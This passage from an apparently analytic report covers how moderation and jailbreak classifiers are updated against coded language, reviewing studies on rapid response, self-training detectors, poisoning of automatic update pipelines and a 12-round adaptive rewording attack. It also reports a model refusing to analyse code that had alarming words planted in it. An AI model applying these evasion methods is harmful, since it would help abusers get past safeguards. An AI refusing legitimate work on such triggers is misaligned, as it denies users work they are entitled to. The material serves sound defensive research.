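2. A language model summarises the trick behind each one and writes up to 1,000 new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The defender retrains the classifier on these prompts together with ordinary ones.

The team tried this on six jailbreak strategies and showed the system just one example of each. Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Without the synthetic prompts, the average success rate after retraining was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

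The same benchmark included a version that gave the classifier the five most similar stored examples instead of retraining it. Retraining worked better on both the original and modified attacks. Automatically written text-matching rules did nearly as well as retraining on the original attacks but much worse on the modified ones, as expected of a method so similar to a blocklist.

These results come from 2024 models and a fixed set of attacks. Jailbreak strategies also suit this method because the variants of each strategy share a recognisable trick. Given one post with a new coded term, a language model can write a thousand more, which should help the classifier learn the contexts in which the term appears. But the model can't predict which word evaders will use next. Peng and colleagues add that responding quickly is enough only where a single miss does limited harm.

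### Ten months of jailbreaks

Rapid Response still needs someone to identify the first examples. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier could keep itself current without new human labels.

The team first needed data with dates. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and combines 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless prompts sent to a chatbot. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks derive from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks. The team recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws favoured jailbreaks with many votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. Another 900 jailbreaks came from online forums, after the team had gone through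 2,674 badly labelled prompts. Nearly every jailbreak got its own harmful request, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

The team then used the first month of data to train a detector based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate (the share of jailbreaks it missed) rose more than twentyfold, from 0.2% to 5.5%, though that is still low.

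The team tested a remedy called self-training. Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts. The team treats these labels as correct, adds the prompts to the training data and trains a new detector, which labels the next week's prompts. Only the first month's labels come from people. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each version missed at a given false positive rate.

| Detector | Missed, at 1% false positives | Missed, at 0.1% false positives |
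|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-training did as well as having people label every prompt. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly. The detector will usually label a jailbreak correctly if it resembles last month's, and then learns its new features, which help it recognise the next version. By the last month, the fixed detector was missing 5.5% of jailbreaks at the stricter threshold, while the self-trained one was missing 0.3%.

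The method has to start from a good detector. When the team started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at 1% false positives, no better than a detector that never retrained. A detector retrained on human labels every week still missed only 0.2%. The team also tried to save computing power by retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, but this removed the benefit, raising misses from 0.2% to 2.2%. The detector is most likely to have mislabelled those prompts, so training on them alone concentrates its mistakes.

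Self-training works poorly when jailbreaks change suddenly. The team tested two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that look nothing like the human-written ones in the dataset. Of those that got a harmful answer from the chatbot, the self-trained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second system, which the team calls active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the chatbot answers those too. Social media moderation has no equivalent test, because a coded post doesn't produce an answer that reveals its meaning.

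The dataset may also make self-training look better than it would be in practice. Its 3,000 JailbreakChat samples come from only 76 different jailbreaks, so once a detector has learned one, the same jailbreak will appear many more times. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

Another of their assumptions, that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, matters more for coded language. The assumption is reasonable for a jailbreak, but the correct label for a post about "goyslop" might differ between 2023 and 2026. When people start using "accountant" in its coded sense, a detector trained only on the ordinary sense will confidently label their posts innocent. Self-training would then add those posts to the training data as innocent examples, making the detector more confident in the wrong label.

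### Noticing the unfamiliar

Alternatively, the system can pick out messages unlike its training data and learn from those. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues built such a system with Transurban, a toll-road company that uses a chatbot for customer service. They had found that LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but as few as 12% after the researchers disguised them.

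AdaptiveGuard is based on GPT-2, a very small language model. It turns each message x into a vector f(x) and measures how far that vector is from the average safe training message and from the average unsafe one:

d(x) = the smaller of √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)] for μ = μ(safe) and μ = μ(unsafe)

Here μ is the average vector of a class, and Σ describes how much the training vectors vary in each direction. The formula, known as the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training messages vary little. The system treats a message as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds that of 99% of the training messages.

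In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, the system had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%. It then learned from the unfamiliar prompts through small updates that leave most of the model unchanged. It typically reached its best performance on a new kind of jailbreak after two updates, each with one example, although the hardest kind took 38. Its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, so it didn't forget what it had learned earlier.

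As in the SeTox test, harmful messages were far more common than on a real platform. The system flagged 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, which would be about 350 in every 10,000 harmless messages. Yang and colleagues tested the updates only with actual jailbreaks, so their results don't show what happens if the system also learns from such false alarms. They had also trained the system on 17,176 jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, so it may have learned to recognize jailbreaks more than unfamiliar input in general.

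Unusual wording is a poor guide to coded language. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that a trigger like AdaptiveGuard's may never react to harmful content that reads like ordinary traffic. Reassigned words such as "accountant" are an extreme case, because the messages containing them can be completely ordinary sentences.

Since April 2026, their own system has been the main way that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, updates its safety classifier. It looks for harmful content on new topics in a similar way, by measuring each conversation's average distance from its ten nearest training examples. But it acts only when at least 30 unfamiliar conversations form a cluster, and a person then decides whether the cluster is a new harm, a harmless trend or noise. Staff also supply new jailbreaks from customer feedback, internal testing and security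 forums, and customers report topics the classifier has missed.

Once staff confirm a problem, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new topic such as gambling, the harmless examples cover the same subject, so the classifier can't just learn to flag every mention of it. The system then checks the labels, selects more of the examples that the current classifier gets wrong, and retrains it. Handling a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours, and each threat could occupy the team for a few days to two weeks. In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further human help.

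In the illustrative model, with terms that last 30 days on average, cutting a two-week lag to one day would raise coverage from 63% to 97%. But Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm the threat. The time it takes to find 30 examples adds to this, and for a rare code it could be longer than the rest of the delay. Ming and colleagues criticise systems that store examples because such systems can't store an attack before it appears, but their own system also has to wait for examples.

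What a defender monitors affects how soon they notice a problem. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *DriftGuard* that measuring overall change in the text can miss changes that matter for safety. If one post in a thousand starts using a new slur, the overall statistics hardly move. Their system therefore also tracks attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, how toxic it rates the posts and how many toxic posts it misses. When any of these measures crosses its threshold, the system retrains the classifier, mostly on toxic posts it is likely to miss and innocent posts it is likely to flag.

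This raised recall from 0.71 to 0.85 when the team moved a classifier from one dataset to a much harder one, DynaHate. On comments from a later period of the same forum data, which is closer to ordinary drift, recall rose only from 0.845 to 0.878. Although retraining on uncertain prompts had hurt the self-trained jailbreak detector, difficult examples helped here, probably because Xin and colleagues had correct labels for them. A live platform would need reviewers to provide those labels, and it can't count the toxic posts it has missed until someone finds them.

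### Retraining or editing

Both approaches can bring a classifier up to date, but they differ in how quickly they work and how easily people can check and correct the result.

| | Editing a knowledge base | Retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, once the cases are ready | Minutes to hours in Class-RAG | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor, including writing the examples; often days or weeks by hand |
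| Undoing a mistake | Delete or correct the entry | Restore an older version and lose later improvements, or retrain without the bad examples |
| Transparency | People can read the entry, its date and its evidence | People can read the training data, but not what the model learned from it |

Being able to undo an update matters most for terms whose meaning is still changing. A defender who decides that "goyslop" no longer deserves suspicion can rewrite one entry in the knowledge base and add some innocent examples. If the classifier learned the term through retraining, the old association is spread across the model's parameters, and the defender has to find enough new examples to outweigh it. The kind of self-training that Piet and colleagues tested makes this harder, because each round keeps all the earlier data.

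An entry also gives an affected user something specific to dispute. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, outsiders couldn't tell that its treatment of a word had changed. A defender can avoid that problem by numbering its versions and publishing test results for each one. A knowledge base is only partly transparent too, since people can see which entries the classifier received but not how much weight it gave them.

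Retraining handles variants better, as the Rapid Response results show, and doesn't lengthen the prompt. But it lets errors spread unnoticed more easily, especially if nobody reads the new examples. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders can corrupt automatic update pipelines, including the kind Anthropic uses, through the cases those pipelines learn from.

The two methods work well in sequence. A defender can add an entry on the day it confirms a term, review how the classifier handles real messages, and later use those messages as training data. If the entry is wrong, the defender can remove it before the model is trained on the mistake.

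A middle option is to leave the classifier unchanged and correct its output. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a small add-on that reads a classifier's internal activity, estimates how likely each decision is to conflict with the defender's policy, and reverses the ones that are probably wrong. It caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. In a simulated deployment, it repaired most episodes of drift without retraining. This should work best when the classifier's internal activity contains signs of harm but its decision is wrong. If the classifier processes the coded "accountant" exactly as it processes the ordinary one, the add-on has no signal to use, and someone still has to supply the coded meaning.

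## Lists that are too broad

An entry can be correct and up to date and still do more harm than good, because many coded terms are also common words. Suppose a word appears in 10,000 messages a day on a platform, and 50 of those messages use it in a coded sense. If the defender puts the word on a blocklist, the filter flags all 10,000 messages. Its precision on this word is 0.5%, so a reviewer would have to read 199 innocent messages for every harmful one.

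Adding one common word to a good list can sharply reduce its precision. Suppose the other entries flag 1,000 messages a day and 900 of those are harmful, a precision of 90%. If the list flags 11,000 messages with the common word added, 950 of them harmful, its precision falls below 9%.

A classifier that reads the rest of the message can do better, but it has to be extremely good at recognising innocent uses. If it catches a share r of the coded uses and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent ones, then

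precision = 50r / (50r + 9,950f)

The table shows the result for a classifier that catches 80% of the coded uses, or 40 a day.

| Share of innocent uses wrongly flagged | Innocent messages flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 498 | 7% |
| 1% | 100 | 29% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 89% |

A classifier that correctly clears 99% of the innocent uses still produces more wrong flags than correct ones. That may be good enough if people review the flags, since they would read 140 messages instead of 10,000, but it isn't good enough for automatic removal.

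Language models can meet this standard for some words. In the Stanford tests of opioid slang, opioid uses of "smack" were about as rare as the coded uses in the invented example. The best model's F1 of 0.862 implies that it wrongly flagged no more than about nine of the innocent tweets, or 0.15%. The weakest model could have wrongly flagged up to about 45. But people tend to write about heroin and about hitting someone in quite different terms, so the rest of the tweet usually shows which meaning is intended. The surrounding text is less often enough to identify hateful codes.

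### Why evaders choose common words

A defender can list an invented word such as "gorillion" with few false positives, since hardly anyone writes it innocently. Listing an everyday word flags everyone who uses it, so an evader who picks a common word is counting on the defender to find the false positives unacceptable.

In 2016, some 4chan users openly tried to poison the machine-learning tools that Google had just announced against online abuse. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the site's politics board, describes a thread of 22 September that called for "Operation Google", in which users would write "Google" in place of a slur for Black people and "Skype" in place of one for Jews. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) also mentions "Bings" for Asian people. A blocklist with "Google" on it would have flagged everyone who mentioned the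 search engine, and a classifier retrained on the hateful posts might have learned to treat the company's name as a sign of abuse.

The campaign was small and brief. On the first day, "google" appeared on the board at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost twice its normal rate. The burst was over by 26 September, though both words remained somewhat more common than before. The board's users wrote the original slurs as often as ever, so they were mostly adding the code words rather than replacing the slurs with them.

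On Twitter, the same study counted five of the campaign's hashtags in a 1% sample of public tweets. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of 3 million sampled tweets, which suggests roughly 500 on the whole site. The count leaves out tweets that used the code words without a hashtag. Even so, the study found the press coverage hard to reconcile with such low numbers.

A defender who had listed "Google" in response would have gone on flagging innocent messages long after the four-day burst. Listing some of the hashtags would have caused far fewer false positives. Almost nobody would write "#dumbgoogles" innocently, although "#googlehangout" could also have referred to Hangouts, Google's chat service at the time. The code words were often easy to recognise in context. Magu and colleagues describe them as harmless words that seem out of place in posts full of hate, and "Googles"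 is an odd plural for a company. An evader who also made the rest of the message sound ordinary would have given a classifier much less evidence.

### What listing would cost

The most detailed estimate of this cost comes from research on state censorship in China, where the people changing their wording were activists and not evaders in this report's sense. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, considered what would happen if users of the social network Sina Weibo replaced censored keywords with similar-sounding strings of common characters. They searched 11.7 million public posts for such strings, and found an average of 5,510 accidental matches per keyword. They then scaled this up to the whole network, which carried about 100 million posts a day:

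5,510 / 11.7 million × 100 million ≈ 47,000 innocent posts per keyword per day

47,000 × 422 keywords ≈ 20 million innocent posts per day

Blocking all the replacements would therefore remove about a fifth of everything people posted. The alternative was to have people read the matches, which would take more than 15 hours per keyword per day if each person read 50 posts a minute. All 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

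These figures are rough. Adding up the matches for each keyword counts a post twice if it matches replacements for two keywords, which makes the total too high. But the paper's procedure divides each keyword's matches by its number of replacements, usually 20. The figure of 47,000 posts therefore seems to estimate how many would match if one typical replacement per keyword were listed, and listing all the replacements would match more.

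Computers could now do most of this reading. At the speed Apple reported for ADRAG, about 5 milliseconds per message, a classifier would need around four minutes for 47,000 posts. The remaining problem is errors. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent posts would flag 470 a day for each keyword, and a defender with hundreds of such keywords would again need a large staff or have to accept many wrongful removals.

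### Slurs that communities have reclaimed

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to handle, because friendly and hateful uses can be worded identically. Chance and Chang audited how well moderation systems tell the two uses apart, using 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post.

The audit covered four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation model, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Neither group was consistently better. Across all 300 posts, agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. The two analysts who labelled drug terms for JEDIS agreed with each other far more closely.

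| Slur | Agreement with community annotators |
|---|---|
| N-word | Below chance for nearly every system; the best score was 0.04 |
| F-word | Above or below chance, depending on the model family |
| B-word | Highest of the three |

The systems did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities and best on the b-word, whose reclaimed use, according to the paper, has spread widely among dominant groups. Chance and Chang don't claim to know why, but one plausible reason is that the models saw more friendly uses of the b-word in training.

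About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions of the two uses. WildGuard had an accuracy of 37% and flagged every reclaimed post, so a platform that removed whatever it flagged would have removed every one of those posts.

Several features of the test make the systems look worse than they might be in practice. WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots, and the audit counted any flag from it as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. The general-purpose models date from around 2024. Almost half the posts came from Dynahate, the dataset in which writers edited sentences to reverse their labels, so many probably aren't things community members really said to each other. It is also unclear how the paper obtained labels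 and written reasons from OpenAI's moderation model, which normally returns only flags and scores.

The annotators and the models also had different instructions. The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt gave the models no information about the author. A model could reasonably treat the n-word as more likely to be harmful when it comes from a stranger. The second prompt, which included the definitions, instructed the models to assume an in-group author. This removes most of the mismatch, but agreement still didn't exceed 0.30.

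### Can an entry supply the missing context?

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions supplied at the moment of decision can't replace contextual judgement, mainly because the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on the speaker and their relationship to the community, which the text often doesn't reveal. They add that even annotators with personal experience of these words disagreed about some posts, so a fixed definition is unlikely to settle those cases.

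They also studied the models' explanations. When the prompt included definitions, the explanations for all three slurs converged on the same words, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". More specific descriptions that the models had produced on their own, such as "affectionately" for the b-word, disappeared. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the prompt with definitions, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models were repeating the definitions without using them to tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

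That evidence is fairly weak, because a model that used the definitions well would probably repeat their vocabulary too. The changes in the labels are more informative, and they were mixed. Definitions moved the labels closer to the annotators' for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model, and further away for Llama 3 and WildChat. The other two systems can't take definitions.

ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation. They attribute the gain to a general lowering of its scores, which would also let more real abuse through. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the statement may also have helped ShieldGemma tell them apart.

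A defender could reply that a knowledge base entry can include innocent examples as well as a definition, and can describe who uses the word in which sense. The audit compared only two prompts, so it doesn't rule this out. Chance and Chang list retrieval and examples from the community among the alternatives they didn't test.

Results from other systems suggest that innocent examples would help some classifiers and not others. Labelled precedents helped Jev but made Laya flag too many posts. Class-RAG gave too little weight to safe examples, so adding more of them may not help it much. Any system that retrieves by similarity can also match a friendly post to a hateful one just because they share wording.

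Examples also can't overcome a limit on any classifier that reads only the message. Suppose that out of 100 posts with exactly the same words, 70 are friendly and 30 are abusive. The classifier has to give all 100 the same label, so it can label at most 70 correctly, however good its entry is.

To get past that limit, the classifier needs information from outside the message. The platform could supply the earlier conversation, the name of the forum, and whether the two people often talk to each other. This wouldn't require a record of anyone's race or sexuality, which would be dangerous to keep and easy for an evader to fake. Knowing that the speaker belongs to a community wouldn't always be enough anyway, because members sometimes use the community's slur to insult each other.

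The reply is therefore convincing for words such as "smack", where the surrounding text usually reveals the meaning and models have done well in tests. But no one has yet shown that richer entries work for reclaimed slurs. Until someone does, it seems safer to follow Chance and Chang's recommendation to send cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers and involve the communities in setting the policy.

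They extend their argument to slang that changes quickly, on the grounds that a definition in a prompt is static. This part is less persuasive because the defender can edit a definition as soon as the meaning changes. The problem there is update lag, which a better-maintained knowledge base would reduce.

### Ordinary users who avoid words

Broad filters also affect people whose messages they never flag, because users who fear a filter replace the words they think it catches. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) lists many such substitutions, including "droogs" for drugs and both "alphabet mafia" and "leg booty" for LGBT people.

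Some substitutes come to be used for more than evading moderation. "Le dollar bean", from the spelling "le$bian", became a popular way for lesbian TikTok users to describe themselves after a couple used it in a video, according to University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024). Others show which side the writer takes in a political dispute.

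In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a YouTube spokesperson says the company has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok call the idea a myth. Creators can't check these claims. TikTok publishes no official list, as PBS's *Is social media censorship unaliving language* points out, so creators share guesses and sometimes censor themselves for no reason.

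A platform with no list of banned words can still penalise some words in practice. A trained classifier may give a post a higher toxicity score for including "lesbian" if that word often appeared in abusive training examples. Chance and Chang cite several earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers associated identity terms and dialect with toxicity. A user who wrongly believes that a platform keeps a list could therefore still be right that it penalises certain words.

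There is good evidence that platforms have suppressed some legitimate content. BBC News reports that its own investigation and one by Human Rights Watch found that Facebook and Instagram had systematically restricted Palestinian users and content after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Meta admitted mistakes but denied deliberately suppressing anyone. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to hold back posts by users who were poor, disabled, LGBTQ+ or "ugly". TikTok said this was a blunt measure against bullying that it had since dropped. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta openly limited the reach of political content.

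These cases involve people and topics more than individual words, so they don't show that changing a word would have helped. The same is true of many personal experiences. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* quotes a sex educator who started saying "seggs" after TikTok's moderation system repeatedly flagged her videos and she lost her account. She had good reason to think that her subject attracted flags, but her experience doesn't show whether saying "seggs" attracts fewer.

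A creator's own statistics can also mislead. In August 2025, during protests against immigration raids in the US, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles because they thought platforms were hiding news of the demonstrations. BBC News reports that the linguist Adam Aleksic told viewers there was no evidence of this. He thinks the code made the videos more popular because viewers enjoyed being in on it, and that this popularity then convinced people the censorship was real. A creator who compared a coded video with a plain one could have seen the coded one do better and wrongly concluded that the platform was suppressing the plain one.

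To test whether a particular word affects how widely a platform shows a video, researchers would have to post the same video many times from similar accounts, choosing at random whether to use the plain word or the substitute. They would also have to measure how widely the platform showed each video before viewers could react, since reactions alone could cause a difference. These reports rely on leaks, investigations and creators' experiences, so they leave the question largely open.

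The belief does harm even where it is wrong. The comedian Alex Pearlman began calling Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos about Epstein in one day, and he told BBC News that much of the audience doesn't know whom he means. Other creators avoid some subjects altogether.

Broad lists also hurt defenders, because evaders are harder to spot when innocent people use the same code. Suppose that 1,000 people a day write "unalive" and 100 of them are harassing someone (the numbers are again invented). If fear of a broad filter leads another 9,000 ordinary users to adopt the word, the harmful share falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, although the amount of harassment hasn't changed. By filtering too broadly, the defender has made its own entry for "unalive" much harder to use.

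### Filters that people choose for themselves

Many platforms let users hide posts that contain words they choose. A survivor of sexual assault might mute "rape", for example. In his essay against "unalive", Dash argues that euphemisms make such tools ineffective. He describes people discussing a rape case in October 2026 by writing "r*pe", "grape" or a grape emoji. A filter for the word "rape" would miss all of these. He does not object to content warnings, or to established abbreviations such as "SA" for sexual assault, which readers can add to their filters.

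Dash offers an argument but no measurements, though the mechanism is simple. A personal filter of this kind is a small blocklist and has the same weaknesses as a large one. A user who adds "grape" to catch the euphemism will also lose posts about fruit and wine. Each user also has to discover every new euphemism separately, usually by reading the kind of post they wanted to avoid.

A platform that already maintains a contextual knowledge base could also use it for personal filters. When someone mutes "rape", the software could look up the coded terms with that meaning and use a classifier to select which posts containing "grape" to hide. The platform could accept more false positives here than in moderation. If the filter wrongly hides a recipe from one person who asked for a cautious filter, everyone else can still read the recipe and its author isn't penalized. The platform could therefore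 use the same entry with a low threshold for personal filters and a much higher one for removing posts.

### Words planted to cause a refusal

People can also exploit an overly broad filter by adding alarming words. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (2026), a blog post by the reverse engineer veritas, reports that OpenAI's Astra refused to analyse a website's code that contained alarming words unrelated to the request, while the Chinese model GLM-5.3 complied. veritas infers that whoever wrote the code added them to stop AI models from examining it.

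Evaders normally want a false negative, but here the goal was apparently a false positive. Astra refused even though the prompt explained that the names in the code were probably misleading. This is one person's informal test of one script, so it can't show how often the trick works. But it suggests a risk for defenders who use AI models to study suspicious material, since anyone who knows which words cause a refusal can put them in material they don't want examined.

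## How evaders adapt, and what limits them

Rewording that hides a message from a classifier may also hide it from the intended readers. An evader could get past almost any classifier by typing random letters, but nobody would understand the message. A drug seller needs buyers to recognise the offer, and someone who tells another user to "unalive" themselves needs that user to know the word.

How much this limits an evader depends on the audience. An illegal casino has to attract strangers, so its code must be one they can guess. A closed group can use a word that means nothing to outsiders, as long as its members have learned it.

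### Two falling curves

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, from Stanford, turns this trade-off into a model. Let d be the amount of rewording, such as the number of words the writer replaces. The share of readers who understand the message is then roughly

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

This is a falling S-shaped curve. Nearly everyone understands a lightly reworded message, but comprehension drops quickly with further rewording and levels off near zero. At d = β, half the readers understand, and α sets how steep the drop is. The paper calls this halfway point the Majority Understandable Modulation, because beyond it most readers cannot follow the message. The point depends on the audience, since readers who share more background with the writer can follow heavier rewording.

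The chance that a classifier flags the message, D(d), falls along a similar curve with its own midpoint and slope. An evader does best at the amount of rewording that maximises

U(d) × [1 − D(d)]

which is the share of readers who understand multiplied by the chance that the classifier misses the message.

To test the model, the team wrote 20 short false statements about COVID-19 that GPT-4o correctly classified as misinformation. GPT-4o then identified the words that most affected its classification. A researcher reworded each statement using each of seven strategies, including altered spellings, abbreviations, emoji and code words, at five levels from about 10% to about 50% of the words, which produced 700 items. Seven language models judged whether each item contained misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to restore the original words. The models stood in for both the classifier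 and human readers, as the study had no human participants.

With GPT-4o-mini, about 2.7 code words were enough for half the statements to escape detection, although the paper's appendix gives 3.7. The model lost the meaning much sooner, because its success at restoring the original words fell below half at 0.85 code words. It therefore usually failed to restore them when a statement contained even one. The other six models also lost the meaning before they stopped detecting the statements. Their success fell to half at between 0.5 and 1.2 code words for understanding and between 1.7 and 2.7 for detection. Altered spellings had far less effect. Even at the highest level of misspelling, GPT-4o-mini flagged more than 80% of the statements and could restore most of the words.

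The code-word results may overstate the defenders' advantage. They suggest that readers would be lost before the classifier was, but restoring the words was a harder task than classifying the statements. To restore a word, the model had to produce something at least 95% similar to the original, while a human reader can often get the gist without knowing every word. The classifier could also rely on the words the researcher had left unchanged. A model can even flag a statement because it looks odd, without working out what it means, which the team suspects happened with emoji.

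The detection results have the opposite problem. A statement containing three code words that nobody has seen before may no longer spread misinformation to anyone, so letting it through counts as a classifier error but may do little harm.

The S-shape is also better established for detection than for comprehension. Detection declined significantly with more rewording in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, while comprehension did so in 33. Each curve is based on six points and 20 statements, all in English and about one subject.

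### Readers who already know the code

The code words in this experiment were new to everyone, but a real code has an audience that already knows it. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) measured how much that knowledge matters to human readers. They collected 100 slang expressions that children and young teenagers use on gaming, social media and video platforms. They asked 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators what the expressions meant, whether they could be harmful and how their meaning changed with context. "Let him cook", for example, can be encouragement or mockery depending on the context.

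| Group | Meaning | Changes with context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude, the best of four models in 2025 | 68% | 56% | 42% |

The true gap is probably smaller, because the young users' own interpretations set the standard for a correct answer, and because they saw the expressions in screenshots while the parents filled in an online questionnaire. The groups were also small, and most of this slang isn't meant to evade anything. Even so, the professional moderators recognised possible harm less than half as often as the children did, and parents understood only 31% of the expressions less than three months old.

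Models may have a similar problem with Chinese sound-alikes, which readers decode from pronunciation and shared background. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded online reviews, cites benchmarks in which language models often relied on memorised patterns instead of reasoning from the sounds. Such a model should do well on old substitutions and worse on new ones.

A contextual knowledge base gives the classifier some of the background that the in-group already shares. In the Stanford model, this moves the detection curve to the right, so the evader has to replace more words to escape detection. The table below illustrates this by showing the evader's success, U(d) × [1 − D(d)]. The "strangers" column uses the curves that the team fitted to GPT-4o-mini's results with code words. The other columns keep the same slopes but assume that half the insiders can still follow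 a message with four code words, and that a classifier with relevant entries catches half the messages with five. These two midpoints are invented.

| Code words in the message | Strangers, no entries | Insiders, no entries | Insiders, with entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | Under 1% |
| 2 | Under 1% | 26% | 1% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 60% | 5% |
| 4 | Under 1% | 44% | 9% |
| 5 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

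An evader writing for strangers never has a success rate above 2%, because strangers can't follow the code. When writing for insiders, the same evader reaches 60% with three code words. The knowledge base entries cut the evader's best success rate to 9%, and reaching it now takes four code words, which half the insiders don't understand.

The entries help only with the terms they cover. If the group adopts a new term, the classifier loses its advantage, but members also have to learn the term. Until they do, fewer of the group's own readers understand its messages.

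Groups that recruit also have to teach newcomers the vocabulary, and defenders can read any explanations posted in public, such as the comments under the *Daily Mail* video in which users taught each other the codes. A closed group can teach its terms in private. The need to be understood therefore restrains advertisers, scammers and recruiters more than it restrains a small circle of people who already know each other.

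### Letting the evader try again

Repeated attempts loosen this limit, because someone whose post disappears can try other wordings until one escapes the classifier and still makes sense. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, simulated this with language models and found that evasion and accurate understanding improved together over repeated rounds. Part of this joint improvement was built into the scoring, because any conversation the simulated moderator stopped scored zero for understanding.

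Most tests of classifiers use fixed messages, so they don't measure what happens when a writer sees which disguises failed and tries something else. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), for instance, has models moderate Chinese text in which some characters are disguised. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 67.5% on the original text to between 55% and 63% on the disguised versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 64.6% on the original and between 60% and 65% on the disguised versions. For good models, these disguises may be only a modest problem when the writer doesn't adapt them.

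Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built *EvoHarmBench*, an adaptive evaluation for content moderation. The team, mostly from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 real messages that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The messages covered five kinds of violation: pornographic content, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that draws users away to other sites or accounts. Professional moderators recorded what each message really meant.

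The team sorted the messages into 229 clusters, each with up to 25 messages of similar meaning and wording. The test runs separately on each cluster:

1. A language model rewrites every message in the cluster according to one shared set of instructions.
2. The classifier under test decides whether to block each rewritten message and gives a reason.
3. A comparison model reads the original and the rewritten message and scores how well the harmful meaning has survived.
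4. Another model studies the failures and revises the instructions. The revision stands only if it raises the cluster's score.

The process runs for 12 rounds. The cluster's score is

score = average of b × c over all messages

where b is 1 if the classifier lets the message through and 0 if it blocks it, and c runs from 0 to 1 according to how much of the harmful meaning remains. Suppose three of four rewritten messages get through, with c values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.425. For the final results, the team counted an attack as successful if the message got through and c was at least 0.5, which would be two of these four. Gibberish would therefore earn nothing, however easily it passed.

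The table compares the 12-round test with a one-shot test, in which the same classifiers used the same prompts to judge the original, unrewritten messages.

| Model used as the classifier | Missed in the one-shot test | Successful attacks after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
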